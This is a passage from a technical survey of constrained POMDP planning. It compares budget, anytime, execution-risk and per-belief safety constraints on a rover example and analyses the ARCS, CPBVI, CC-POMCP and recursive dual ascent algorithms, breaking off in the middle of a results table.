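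Sootla and colleagues tested how much a trained agent needs the remaining budget as an input. Without it, an agent balancing a double pendulum performed much worse and left much of its budget unused. Removing the input did little harm on a simpler pendulum task, where every run began in nearly the same position. The remaining budget at any given time was then similar across runs, so the input added little information.

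For the pairs, Ho and colleagues define a Bellman update, which improves estimates of future reward and cost by looking one step ahead. At each pair it considers only the actions with

$$Q_C^{\pi}\big((b,d),a\big) \le d$$

and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. If no action qualifies, the update records an infinite cost. They prove that applying it to an optimal admissible policy leaves the expected rewards unchanged and produces a policy that is still admissible, which is their version of Bellman's principle. The costs can change, because two optimal policies may earn the same reward and use different amounts of the budget.

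A further theorem says that repeating the update leads to the optimal rewards from any *well-behaved* starting estimate. A pair is hopeless if no admissible policy exists from it, and a well-behaved estimate assigns an infinite cost to every hopeless pair and a cost of at most $d$ to all the others. An action then passes the cost test exactly when it can't lead to a hopeless pair. Any chance of reaching one would make the action's cost infinite, and otherwise the averaging step from the proof about coin tosses shows that its cost is at most $d$. The set of permitted actions therefore stays the same in every round. This leaves an ordinary decision problem with some actions removed, in which each update multiplies the largest error in the expected rewards by at most $\gamma$. The update is therefore a *contraction* and has only one fixed point.

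This also completes the proof about coin tosses. A policy can randomize after infinitely many histories, and the proof does not cover the case where the replacement never ends. But an ordinary discounted problem with finitely many actions has a deterministic optimal policy, and it still has one after some actions are removed.

The fixed point is unique only where an admissible policy exists, because the update does not change the reward estimate at pairs that have no such policy.

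The usual initial cost estimate, zero everywhere, can make a policy that exceeds the budget look admissible. Suppose an agent that falls into a pit incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total discounted cost is 10, so an agent that enters with a remaining budget of 9 will exceed it. But after $n$ updates from zero, the planner has counted only $n$ steps of cost, or $10(1 - 0.9^n)$, which stays below 9 for the first 21 updates. Until then, the planner may recommend entering the pit for some reward at the bottom. Ho and colleagues conclude that a planner has to work out which policies are admissible before dynamic programming can be effective, and much of their algorithm, ARCS, is devoted to this.

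The contraction depends on including the budget in the state. In Gan and Mandal's work, the limit on future cost depends on the current state and not on past cost. They update sets of achievable rewards and costs, and this update is generally not a contraction. Even when the fixed point is unique, the optimum can be hard to compute. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that in fully observed problems where the accumulated cost may never exceed a budget, even useful approximations to the best policy are NP-hard to find.

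### When the model charges a cost

The cost function $C(s,a)$ depends on the state and the action, but not on the action's outcome. If an action might cause a crash, the engineer therefore has to decide where to record the damage. This choice makes no difference under a starting budget as long as the expected total cost is the same, but under the RC-POMDP it can change what the agent is allowed to do.

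Suppose a robot can take a shortcut with a 1% chance of a crash. A crash costs 100, the budget is 5, and there is no discounting. One way to track the budget is to subtract the shortcut's expected cost, $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, when the robot takes it. The remaining budget is then 4 whether or not the robot crashes, so the shortcut is admissible.

Another engineer assigns no cost to the shortcut and a cost of 100 to the crashed state, which the robot can observe. The expected cost from the start is still 1. But the robot can now reach a history in which it has seen that it crashed, has accumulated no cost so far, and has a conditional expected cost of 100. That exceeds the limit, so the robot may not take the shortcut. The shortcut would be inadmissible even if the robot crashed only once in a million trips. If the robot had no crash detector, the second engineer's model would also allow the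 shortcut, because the robot would assign a crash a probability of 1%, giving an expected cost of 1.

The rover's problem is sensitive in the same way. So far, the rover has incurred the expected damage as a cost when it enters a cave. Suppose the engineer instead assigns a cost of 10 to a "damaged" state that the rover observes on the way out. Either cave might have rocks whatever the sensor reports, so entering either one could lead to an observed cost of 10, which exceeds the budget of 4. The bypass also exceeds the budget, so no admissible policy exists. Under the original accounting, the rover could follow its sensor and earn 6.

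Counting damage when the agent makes the decision seems right if the agent can do nothing about the damage afterwards. This fits Chong and colleagues' principle that a constraint should apply to the consequences of what the decision maker controls. If the robot can no longer prevent a crash once it has taken the shortcut, the crash is a consequence of taking the shortcut, and the constraint should apply when the robot chooses its route.

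But if an engineer charges everything in advance, the limit no longer constrains decisions the robot still has to make. Suppose 90 of the 100 units are unavoidable after a crash, and the other 10 come from driving on with a broken wheel instead of stopping. If the shortcut is charged the whole expected cost of 1, driving on adds no further charge, so the limit doesn't require the robot to stop. A better model charges 0.9 for the shortcut and 10 for driving on. After a crash the robot has only 4.1 left, which is less than the charge for driving on, so it has to stop.

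So the engineer has to separate the damage that a decision makes unavoidable from the damage that later decisions can still prevent. The RC-POMDP's definition doesn't make this separation, and two careful engineers could divide the damage from the same accident differently.

### Costs the agent discovers later

Later observations also never change the charged cost, because each term of $W$ uses the belief the agent held when it acted. Suppose a rover with a budget of 5 enters cave A after observing "not rocky", for a charge of 2, and then inspects its wheels. The actual cost was 10 if the wheels are ruined and 0 if they are undamaged, but in both cases $W$ is 2 and the remaining budget is 3.

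The rover with ruined wheels may therefore make another drive with an expected cost of 3, although it already knows that it has used twice its budget. The undamaged rover may not make a drive with an expected cost of 4, although it has used none of its budget. After the inspection, the RC-POMDP guarantees that the expected cost from then on is at most 3, but not that the total, given everything the rover now knows, is within 5.

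Kim and colleagues say their solver uses expected costs because policies for constrained POMDPs, as usually defined, do not depend on the actual costs, just as ordinary POMDP policies do not depend on the rewards received. They add that if policies could depend on actual costs, a planner could include those costs in the state or use sample-path constraints. This explanation fits best when the agent never learns what an action cost, but a rover that inspects its wheels learns this through an ordinary observation.

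Revising $W$ after each observation would make the rule much stricter. The inspection would then raise $W$ from 2 to 10 in one run out of five, exceeding the budget of 5. Every policy that enters cave A, even after a report of clear ground, and then inspects the wheels would be inadmissible. If the original charge is kept, the rover remains within its limit even when a reasonable risk turns out badly.

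Deducting expected cost from the budget, rather than actual cost, suits a limit on how much risk the agent may knowingly take, but not a limit on a physical supply. If the rover was expected to burn 2 of its 5 units of fuel and its gauge shows that it burned 4, its remaining budget is 3 but its tank holds 1. To keep the plan within the fuel in the tank, an engineer has to make the fuel level part of the state and restrict what the rover can do when fuel runs low.

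## Other rules that bind after every history

The RC-POMDP limits the total expected cost along each history. Other rules apply after every history but limit something else, such as the cost still to come, the cost actually incurred or the chance that the agent is in danger now. They also differ in whether an agent that has been careful so far may take more risk later.

### Limits on the cost still to come

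Gan and Mandal give each state $s$ its own limit $\theta(s)$ on future cost, in a model they call a *subprocess-constrained MDP*. After every history $h_t$ that a policy $\pi$ can reach, it must satisfy

$$V_C^{\pi}(h_t) \le \theta(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the current state and $V_C^{\pi}(h_t)$ is the expected discounted cost from then on. Past costs don't count. An agent that has incurred none gets no extra allowance, and an agent that has already incurred a great deal still gets the full limit.

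The total cost of a single run can therefore exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 everywhere and there is no discounting. A rover makes a trip that costs 4, then has a 20% chance of getting an urgent job that costs 5. At the start, the expected cost is $4 + 0.2 \times 5 = 5$. If the job comes up, the expected cost from then on is 5, so the rover may do it, for a total of 9. Under the RC-POMDP, the rover would have only 1 of its limit left after the trip and would have to refuse the job.

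The rule also averages over the agent's own random choices, because $V_C^{\pi}(h_t)$ covers every action the policy might pick next. In the cave problem, if we treat the rover's belief as its state and set the limit to 4 everywhere, the rover may enter cave A a third of the time after "rocky", as under the RC-POMDP with $k = 2$. Once it has entered, the cost of 8 is in the past and no limit applies to it. The rover can also randomize at the start, taking the bypass half the time. The best plan randomizes at both points and earns a reward of 9 at an expected cost of 4. With the same limit, the RC-POMDP allows a reward of only 6, and a limit that applies only at the start allows 10.

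### Why the agent has to remember how it arrived

A *stationary* policy chooses its action, or the probabilities of its actions, from the current state alone. Such policies are good enough for ordinary constrained MDPs but not for Gan and Mandal's model, as their earlier example with two starting states shows. The starting states, $s_1$ (limit 0) and $s_2$ (limit 1), are equally likely, and both lead to $s_3$ (limit 1). At $s_3$, action $b$ has reward 1 and cost 1, while action $a$ has reward 0 and cost 0. The process then ends in a fourth state.

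If a stationary policy ever chooses $b$ at $s_3$, the expected future cost at $s_1$ is above zero, which violates the limit there. A stationary policy must therefore always choose $a$ at $s_3$, so it earns 0. A policy that depends on the starting state can choose $b$ after $s_2$ and $a$ after $s_1$. It earns a discounted reward of $\gamma$ half the time, or $\gamma/2$ on average.

An engineer might accept this loss to get a simpler policy, but Gan and Mandal prove that finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard. This means that nobody knows an efficient method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem remains NP-hard even if the policy only has to be close to the best and may break each limit slightly.

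Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_4$". In the planning problem, a clause is drawn at random, and the agent picks one of its three terms and moves to the state for that variable. If it arrives through "$x_1$", it has already earned its reward and used up its cost limit, so it must take a free action that earns nothing. If it arrives through "not $x_1$", it has earned nothing and needs to take the costly action. A stationary policy has to behave the same way in both cases, so it in effect gives $x_1$ a single truth value. It can earn the maximum only if its values satisfy every clause. An agent that remembers how it arrived can treat $x_1$ as true for one clause and false for another, so it can earn the maximum without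 solving the puzzle.

### Value-set iteration

Allowing the agent to use its history makes the policy longer to write down but easier to compute. Gan and Mandal's method, *value-set iteration*, works out which pairs of expected reward and expected cost the agent can achieve from each state without breaking a limit later. It has four steps:

1. Start with a set of pairs for each state that is certainly large enough. Rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1 at each step, so every achievable pair lies in a square that extends from $-1/(1-\gamma)$ to $1/(1-\gamma)$ in both directions.
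2. For each state $s$, keep a pair $\mathbf{v}$ only if its cost is at most $\theta(s)$ and the agent can build it from action probabilities $\bar\pi(a)$ and pairs $\mathbf{w}(a,s')$ in the current sets of the next states:

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_a \bar\pi(a) \Big[ \big(R(s,a),\, C(s,a)\big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, \mathbf{w}(a,s') \Big].$$

3. Repeat the second step. The sets never grow and never lose an achievable pair, and they converge to exactly the achievable pairs.
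4. Pick the pair with the highest reward at the starting state and make it the agent's target. At each step, the agent splits its target into action probabilities and a new target for each possible next state.

In the four-state example, the achievable pairs at $s_3$ are $(q, q)$, where $q$ is the probability of action $b$. At $s_1$ only $(0,0)$ remains, while at $s_2$ the best pair is $(\gamma, \gamma)$. An agent that starts at $s_2$ therefore arrives at $s_3$ with the target $(1,1)$ and takes $b$, while one that starts at $s_1$ arrives with $(0,0)$ and takes $a$. The agent needs no information about its history beyond this target.

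The sets must start large because the test in the second step can leave more than one collection of sets unchanged. For example, if every state starts with an empty set, every set stays empty, and the planner wrongly reports that no policy can meet the limits.

Computing the exact sets may take infinitely many rounds, and their outlines can become very complicated, so Gan and Mandal round them to a grid. The resulting policy earns within $\epsilon$ of the best reward and breaks each limit by at most $\delta$. For a fixed discount factor, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$. Even so, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and both tolerances at 0.1, their formula gives a grid spacing of 0.005 and about 16 million grid points per state. Each additional kind of cost adds a dimension to the grid. Their code therefore searches for the corners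 of each set instead of checking every point. On an example with 4 states and 5 actions, it finished after 37 rounds.

The model assumes the agent sees the state. A version for POMDPs would need a set of pairs for every reachable belief, and with two actions and two observations there can be over a million histories after ten steps. A planner could use one set for a group of similar beliefs, but it would need a bound on the resulting error, because a pair achievable at one belief may break a limit at another. The POMDP version would also be at least as hard as ordinary POMDP planning, which is the special case where the limits are too loose to matter.

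The engineer would also have to decide what the limit is when the agent is unsure of its state. Suppose the limit is 1 near people and 5 elsewhere, and a robot assigns a 10% probability to someone being nearby. Averaging the limits, weighted by probability, gives 4.6, which hardly protects a person who is there. Using the strictest limit that might apply gives 1, but the robot would then have to obey that limit almost everywhere, since it can rarely rule out that someone is nearby.

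### Limits on the cost actually incurred

A car that has enough fuel on average can still run out on a particular trip. McMahan and Zhu, in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require the actual accumulated cost to stay within a budget $B$ at every step of every run that can occur. This *anytime constraint* involves no averaging, and the agent can use later in a run whatever it saved earlier in that run. Costs can be negative, as when a car refuels, so the limit has to hold at every step and not only at the end. A car that runs out of fuel halfway can't use the fuel it would have bought later. Haviv's sample-path constraints also apply to each run, but they limit its long-run average.

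Their example of how an average limit can fail has two steps. The first step costs either $B$ or nothing, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can earn a reward $x$ at a cost of $B$, or do nothing. Under the anytime constraint, it should take the reward only if the first step cost nothing, which earns $x/2$ on average. If $B$ limits only the expected total, the first step uses half of it on average, and the agent can take the reward half the time without exceeding the limit. An agent that tosses a coin to decide, regardless of what the first step cost, also earns $x/2$ on average and is optimal under the average limit, but its total cost is $2B$ in a quarter of runs.

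The agent gains nothing by exceeding $B$ here. The policy that takes the reward only after a zero-cost first step earns the same amount at the same expected cost, so it is also optimal under the average limit. The example shows that an average limit permits the overrun, but not that it encourages one. The agent gains from an overrun only if the reward is larger after a costly first step. If the reward is $2x$ after a cost of $B$ and $x$ otherwise, the best policy under the average limit takes it only after the costly step, and the total cost reaches $2B$ in half of all runs.

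McMahan and Zhu also argue that the overrun can be arbitrarily large. In their extended example, the first step costs $B/(2\delta)$ with a small probability $\delta$ and nothing otherwise. But when $\delta$ is below 1/2, this cost alone exceeds the budget and no policy can avoid it, so the example is weak evidence against averaging. The earlier rarity bound supports their conclusion better, because it also applies when the agent has a safe alternative.

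Lowering the limit on average cost isn't a good substitute for the anytime constraint. In the original two-step example, a limit of $B/2$ prevents the overrun, but the agent can never take the reward, so it earns nothing. To earn $x/2$ safely, it has to remember what the first step cost. McMahan and Zhu's planner therefore adds the accumulated cost to the state and removes every action that could push that total over the budget at the next step.

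The number of possible accumulated costs can double with each step, and the exact method took about a minute on a 15-step test problem. When McMahan and Zhu rounded the accumulated costs, they could solve 100-step problems in two seconds, but the total cost could exceed the budget by up to 10%. Planning with a slightly smaller budget restores the strict limit but reduces the reward somewhat.

They also prove that the best reward can drop suddenly when the budget changes slightly. For example, if the rover's bypass always costs exactly 5, a rover with a budget of 5 can take it and earn 10. With a budget of 4.99, it has no permitted way through, because either cave might have rocks and cost 10. If the budget applies only to the average cost calculated at the start, the same change reduces the expected reward from 12 to 11.98.

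In a POMDP, the agent may not know how much cost it has accumulated. To satisfy an anytime constraint, it has to keep that cost within the budget in every state it considers possible, however unlikely.

### Limits on the chance of failure

One way to soften a strict limit is to allow a small probability of failure. McMahan and Zhu point out that if failure means exceeding a budget, the softened limit gives the agent no reason to avoid further costs once it is over budget, because they do not make the failure any worse.

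A limit on the chance of entering a forbidden state, such as a collision, is more common in POMDPs. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derive a measure called *execution risk* for this purpose. At any belief, it is the probability that the agent is in a forbidden state now or will enter one later. If $r(b)$ is the probability that the agent is in a forbidden state now, then

$$\mathrm{er}(b) = r(b) + \big(1 - r(b)\big) \sum_o P(o \mid \text{safe so far})\; \mathrm{er}(b_o),$$

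where $b_o$ is the next belief after observation $o$, given that the agent has been safe so far. This counts each run at most once. If an agent has a 10% chance of colliding at each of 20 steps, adding up the probabilities gives 2, which can't be a probability. The execution risk is $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$.

*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) describes Santana and colleagues' problem as maximizing the expected payoff while keeping the execution risk below a bound $\Delta$. If the bound applies only at the start, the agent can offset high risk after one observation with low risk after another, as it does with costs, so with a bound of 0.5 the rover may always enter cave A. To rule this out, the engineer has to apply the bound again after each report.

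Santana and colleagues' algorithm, RAO\*, searches forward from the initial belief and discards branches that are too risky, using an optimistic estimate of the risk in the parts it hasn't explored. The 2018 paper warns that if the search stops early, the policy's actual risk can be much higher than the estimate. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) adds that an action that isn't discarded can still violate the constraint. Both points are consistent with Santana and colleagues' claim that RAO\* finds optimal policies for tasks with a fixed number of steps, but an engineer can't rely on the risk estimate until the search is complete.

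RAO\* also considers only deterministic policies. Suppose the bypass causes wear but no collisions, and the bound at the start is 0.4. The best deterministic policy takes the bypass and earns 10. A rover that randomizes can enter cave A in 80% of runs and take the bypass in the rest, which earns 11.6 at a risk of exactly 0.4.

### Limits on the danger at each belief

Zhitnikov and Indelman's *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* instead limits how dangerous the robot's situation may be at any one time. In its main example, the robot must have a probability of at least $\delta$ of being in a safe state at every belief it can reach within the planning period. Like the RC-POMDP, this rule averages over hidden states but not over observations.

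Whether a belief is acceptable depends only on that belief, so the robot does not have to keep track of a remaining budget. If it replans with the same $\delta$, it applies the same limits as before. Being careful at one step doesn't allow it to take more risk at the next.

But the rule also ignores risks the robot has already taken. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9 and the robot accepts a new 10% chance of a collision at each of ten steps. Its chance of completing all ten safely is only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. In one version of the method, the planner removes the possibility of an earlier collision from the belief before each step, because a robot that is still working must have been safe so far. The rule therefore never adds up the risks across steps. An engineer who wants to limit the chance of losing the robot over a whole mission also needs a limit on execution risk.

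Zhitnikov and Indelman also check the belief after each action but before the next observation. In theory this is redundant, because the probability of safety before the observation is the average of the probabilities after all possible observations. If each of those is at least $\delta$, so is their average. But a planner for continuous observations can check only a sample of them. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9 and an action is safe with probability 0.7, but the planner samples only one observation, after which the probability is 0.95. The check before the observation rejects the action even though it passes the check afterward.

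The extra check doesn't help much with rare histories. If one observation in a thousand means certain danger and the others mean complete safety, the average chance of safety is 0.999, which passes. The planner finds the danger only if it samples that observation, and a thousand independent samples miss it about 37% of the time. The safety guarantee covers the part of the search tree that the planner has already built, so this method is most likely to miss the same histories that an average budget constrains least.

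A rule that must hold with probability one can also forbid every action. If the model treats the robot's movement errors as normally distributed, every action has some chance of sending the robot into an obstacle, however far away the obstacle is. With enough samples, the planner would find an unacceptable belief after every action. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore limit the size of the movement errors, which they justify by noting that a robot can't teleport.

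### The two caves under each rule

Comparing the rules on the rover's problem requires a few assumptions. The bypass always costs 5 in wear and has no risk of collision. Driving onto rocks is the only forbidden event, and because it costs 10, an expected cost of 5 corresponds to a 0.5 probability of driving onto rocks. The subprocess rule treats beliefs as states and sets the limit to 5 for every belief. The rover receives no further observations once it enters a cave. The last column shows what happens if the bypass is closed and the rover has to go through one of the caves.

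| Rule | Cave A allowed after "rocky"? | Best reward | Best reward without the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 5, at the start only | Yes | 12 | 12 |
| RC-POMDP with a budget of 5 | No | 10 | 6 |
| Expected future cost at most 5 after every history | Up to half the time | 10 | 9 |
| Actual cost never above 5 | No | 10 | No permitted plan |
| Execution risk at most 0.5, at the start only | Yes | 12 | 12 |
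| Execution risk at most 0.5 after every history | No | 10 | 6 |
| Probability of safety at least 0.5 at every belief | No | 10 | 6 |

With the bypass open, every rule that applies after each history leads to the same choice. Without the bypass, the rover earns 9 under the subprocess rule because it can toss a fair coin after "rocky". Three of the other rules make it follow its sensor. No plan satisfies the limit on actual cost, because no sensor report makes either cave completely safe.

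The assumption about further observations matters most for the last row. If the rover can sense the rocks as it drives over them, it can reach a belief at which its probability of safety is zero. The rule then forbids both caves after either report, for any positive $\delta$. A designer who picks $\delta = 0.5$ may not realize that the rule allows an even chance of a collision only if the robot can't tell afterwards that it has collided.

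## Algorithms that compute history-wise constrained policies

Ho and colleagues developed ARCS (Admissibility Recursively Constrained Search) to solve RC-POMDPs. They believe it is the first algorithm to do so. ARCS handles one kind of cost and applies the cost limit after every reachable history. Some older planners also track a remaining budget, but they use it to find good plans under a starting budget and don't guarantee that the limit holds after later histories.

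### How ARCS searches

ARCS first ignores reward and computes a policy whose expected cost is close to the lowest possible from every belief. Ho and colleagues use SARSOP, a standard POMDP solver, for this step. The result is a set of *α-vector* pairs, one for each plan. Each pair lists the plan's expected reward and expected cost in every hidden state, and averaging these over a belief gives the plan's expected reward and cost at that belief. The agent falls back on this minimum-cost policy wherever the search has not yet found a better one.

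ARCS then builds a tree. Each node has a belief $b$ and a remaining budget $d$, which are $b_0$ and $\hat{c}$ at the root. Each node has upper and lower bounds on reward and on cost. The lower bound on reward and the upper bound on cost come from a plan the agent could follow, which at first is the fallback. The other two bounds come from a quick optimistic calculation with no budget limit, in which the agent knows more about the state than it actually does.

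The search then repeats three steps:

1. **Sample.** ARCS follows a path down from the root and adds new nodes. Half the time it picks actions and observations at random. Otherwise it picks the action with the highest upper bound on reward, among those that might fit the budget, and the observation that contributes most to the uncertainty at the root.
2. **Back up.** At each sampled node, ARCS recalculates the bounds from the nodes below. To raise the lower bound on reward, it considers only actions whose *upper* bound on cost is within $d$. To reduce the upper bound on reward, it considers every action whose *lower* bound on cost is within $d$, since such an action may still turn out to be admissible.
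3. **Prune.** ARCS removes a node if even its lower bound on cost exceeds $d$, and any action that could lead to a removed node. It also removes an action if another action is certainly admissible and certainly earns more.

ARCS stops when it has an admissible policy and the two bounds on reward at the root differ by at most a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$.

With a budget of 5, the rover's fallback is to follow its sensor, which earns 6 at a cost of 2. The upper bound on the rover's reward is 12. Suppose ARCS samples the approach to the caves and both reports. After "rocky", entering cave A would leave a budget of $5 - 8 = -3$, so ARCS removes that action. Only the other cave remains, and the upper bound on reward at this node drops from 12 to 0. After "not rocky", the rover can enter cave A and earn 12. Approaching the caves therefore has a value of exactly 6, while the bypass earns 10 and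 uses exactly the budget of 5. ARCS removes the approach, both bounds at the root become 10, and the search ends.

### How long the fallback stays within budget

The rover's task ends after two decisions, but many tasks go on indefinitely, and a finite tree can't contain every history. ARCS therefore needs a guarantee about what the fallback will do beyond the tree. Let $C_{\max}$ be the most that the fallback can be charged for a single step at any belief. Over $k$ steps, its charges add up to at most

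$$C_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

Setting this equal to $d$ and rounding down gives the number of steps for which the budget is certain to last:

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\log\big(1 - (d/C_{\max})(1-\gamma)\big)}{\log \gamma} \right\rfloor.$$

With $d = 5$, $C_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, this is $\log 0.75 / \log 0.95 \approx 5.6$, so $k = 5$. Five steps cost at most about 4.52, while six could cost about 5.30. The total charge approaches $1/0.05 = 20$ as the number of steps grows, so a budget of 20 or more never runs out. Any nonnegative budget also never runs out if the fallback has no expected cost from then on, as when the rover has finished its task.

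ARCS calculates $k$ for every leaf of the tree and passes the smallest value up from each set of branches, adding one per step. It accepts a policy as admissible only if $k$ is infinite at the root.

The formula shows a weaker property than the "at least $k$-admissible" that Ho and colleagues claim for the fallback. Under their definition, a $k$-admissible policy must keep its whole expected future cost within the remaining budget at each of the first $k$ checks. A fallback that costs 1 at every step has an expected total of 20, so with a budget of 5 it fails the first check, even though the budget lasts five steps. The two properties coincide when $k$ is infinite, so this doesn't affect the policies that ARCS returns when it finishes. But Ho and colleagues also suggest stopping ARCS at a time limit and reporting the best policy with its $k$. That $k$ is best read as the number of steps the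 budget is sure to last.

### Why ARCS may never finish

Ho and colleagues prove that ARCS is *sound*, meaning that if it stops with a solution, the policy is admissible and earns within $\epsilon$ of the best admissible reward. It is not *complete*, because it can run forever on a problem that has an admissible policy. They say this happens because the calculation of $k$ is cautious and because some problems require an infinitely deep search.

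ARCS replaces $C_{\max}$ with the highest *total* expected cost of the fallback from any belief, which is larger but easier to compute. This makes the calculation more cautious than the formula suggests. If the fallback costs 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.95$, this total is 20, and the budget needed for a permanent guarantee rises from 20 to $20/0.05 = 400$.

Suppose every action costs 1 and the starting budget is 20. Every policy is admissible, since every history has a total cost of 20. After one step, the remaining budget is $(20-1)/0.95 = 20$, so it stays at 20, never reaches 400, and ARCS never finishes. With a budget of 21, the remaining budget reaches 400, but only after 116 steps. With two possible observations at each step, there are $2^{116}$ histories of that length to check.

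Using the exact $C_{\max}$ would fix this example but not a similar one in which the cost of 1 comes only on every other step. A starting budget of about 10.26 just covers that cost, and the remaining budget then alternates between 10.26 and 9.74 and never reaches the required 20.

One remedy would be to allow a small error in the budget as well as in the reward. If each step costs at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, the steps after the first 104 add less than 0.1 to the total discounted cost. A planner that allowed an overrun of 0.1 would never need to search deeper than 104 steps, although the number of histories could still be far too large.

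### Why equal beliefs do not share values

An ordinary POMDP solver such as SARSOP gains a lot from reusing plans across beliefs. When it finds a better plan at one belief, the plan's α-vector immediately gives its value at every other belief. ARCS can't reuse plans as freely, because a plan that is admissible with one remaining budget may be inadmissible with a smaller one. ARCS therefore stores a separate node for each pair of belief and budget.

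This drawback appears in the Tiger problem, a standard test in which an agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The agent can listen for the tiger as often as it likes before opening a door. Contradictory sounds return it to an earlier belief, so a good policy visits the same few beliefs repeatedly. In Ho and colleagues' version, listening has a cost of 1, so the agent usually returns to a belief with a different remaining budget, and ARCS then starts again with a new node.

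To measure the slowdown, Ho and colleagues set the budget to 1,000, which is too high to rule out any policy. After 300 seconds on the Tiger problem, SARSOP had a policy worth 1.93 and ARCS had one worth −1.4. On a bigger problem, in which a rover decides which rocks to sample, SARSOP reached 24.0 after 1,000 seconds and ARCS reached 15.3.

Some sharing is still possible, because any plan admissible with a budget of 3 is also admissible at the same belief with a budget of 4. A planner could therefore copy lower bounds on reward to nodes with larger budgets, and upper bounds to nodes with smaller ones. Ho and colleagues do not describe such a step in ARCS, and they list more efficient ways to represent policies as future work.

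### Remaining budgets as a shortcut

*Point-based value iteration* keeps POMDP planning manageable by updating plans only at a finite sample of beliefs. Kim and colleagues adapted it to constrained POMDPs as CPBVI, which samples pairs of a belief and a remaining budget $d$. For each pair, a linear program finds the mixture of available plans that has the highest expected reward with expected cost at most $d$. With one cost limit, the best mixture needs at most two plans.

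Kim and colleagues criticize an earlier method by Joshua Isom and co-authors because it effectively requires every intermediate plan to meet the cost limit, although the budget applies only from the start. Their own approximate method, CPBVI, samples pairs of a belief and a remaining budget. Sampling budgets makes it faster, because with beliefs alone the planner has no record of how much budget remains at each one and has to keep too many plans. On a problem of raising an alarm soon after a hidden change, their exact method could plan only 5 steps ahead, while CPBVI planned more than 10 steps ahead without difficulty using 500 pairs. CPBVI also handled a ticket-booking dialogue with 1,945 states using only 50 pairs.

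CPBVI's policies don't satisfy a history-wise limit, mainly because they randomize over actions. With a starting budget of 4, the rover still has 4 left after observing "rocky". The linear program then assigns probability 1/3 to entering cave A, for an expected cost of exactly 4. If cave A is drawn, CPBVI resets the budget to 8 and subtracts the cost of 8, leaving zero. In an RC-POMDP, the same choice would leave a budget of $4 - 8 = -4$.

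This shortcut also lowers the reward earned under a starting budget. Because CPBVI divides the budget evenly between the reports while it plans, it does not find the coin-tossing policy that earns 10 with a budget of 4.

Kim and colleagues warn that CPBVI can exceed even the starting budget, because it estimates costs from sampled beliefs and can underestimate them at other beliefs. They suggest using upper bounds on cost when staying within budget matters, as ARCS later did.

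### One multiplier for the whole search

CPBVI and ARCS plan in advance with an explicit model. For larger problems, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced CC-POMCP, which plans while the agent is acting and needs only a simulator. Monte Carlo tree search draws a state from the current belief, simulates a possible future and records the reward and cost. After many simulations, it uses the averages to identify actions that look promising.

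At each history $h$ in the tree, CC-POMCP simulates the action with the highest value of

$$Q_R(h,a) - \lambda\, Q_C(h,a) + \kappa \sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}}.$$

Here $N(h)$ is the number of times the search has visited the history, and $N(h,a)$ is the number of times it has tried the action there. The last term therefore favors actions that the search has rarely tried, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalizes cost. Between simulations, CC-POMCP raises $\lambda$ if the estimated cost at the root exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise, a procedure known as *dual ascent*.

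CC-POMCP uses the same $\lambda$ throughout the tree and compares costs with the budget only at the root, so it guarantees nothing about later histories. After each executed action, the agent subtracts the expected cost from its budget and plans again, but the new search also checks the budget only at its root, which is now the current belief. The search doesn't account for later replanning, so the rover would turn down the bypass and then lose reward when it replans, as before.

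### A multiplier for each history

In *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) argue that a single multiplier also makes the search short-sighted. They illustrate this with a small problem where the best plan is cautious at first and bolder later. Suppose an agent with a budget of 1 can earn 10 immediately at a cost of 2, or take a free step first. After the free step, it can earn 4 at a cost of 1 or stop with nothing. Earning 10 immediately scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 5, and stopping with nothing scores highest when $\lambda$ is above 5. Earning 4 never scores highest at any $\lambda$, although it is the best option that always stays within the budget.

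Their method, *recursive dual ascent*, gives every history its own multiplier. A new history starts with the multiplier of the history it extends. The search then estimates the remaining budget there, using the same update as the RC-POMDP, and raises the multiplier if the expected future cost exceeds that budget or lowers it if the cost is below the budget. In the example, the agent still has a budget of 1 after the free step, so the multiplier there can fall to zero and the search finds the reward of 4. At the root, the multiplier rises until the free step scores higher than the immediate reward of 10.

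Whether this plan is better depends on the constraint. Under a starting budget, the agent could toss a coin to choose between earning 10 at a cost of 2 and stopping with nothing. This earns 5 on average at an expected cost of 1 and is optimal at a single multiplier of 5, as expected from Khan and Subramanian's theorem. So a single multiplier doesn't rule out the best policy under a starting budget, although a search may have trouble settling on the right value. The plan that earns 4 is better only if the agent must stay within its budget even when the coin selects the option that costs 2.

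Stocco and colleagues tested their change on three problems. In their version of the Tiger problem, opening the wrong door is dangerous and listening is the cautious choice. In LightDark, an agent has to find out where it is before moving to a goal, without entering a costly region. In Spillpoint, an operator injects carbon dioxide underground and must avoid leaks. LightDark and Spillpoint have continuous states and observations, so for these the researchers used CPOMCPOW, an extension of CC-POMCP that limits how quickly the search tree branches.

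| Problem | Runs | Budget | Multipliers | Mean reward | Mean cost | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 100 | 0.9 | One | −4.83 | 0.66 | 59% |
| Tiger | 100 | 0.9 | Per history | −16.17 | 0.30 | 27% |
| LightDark | 100 | 0.1 | One | 30.31 | 0.092 | 10% |
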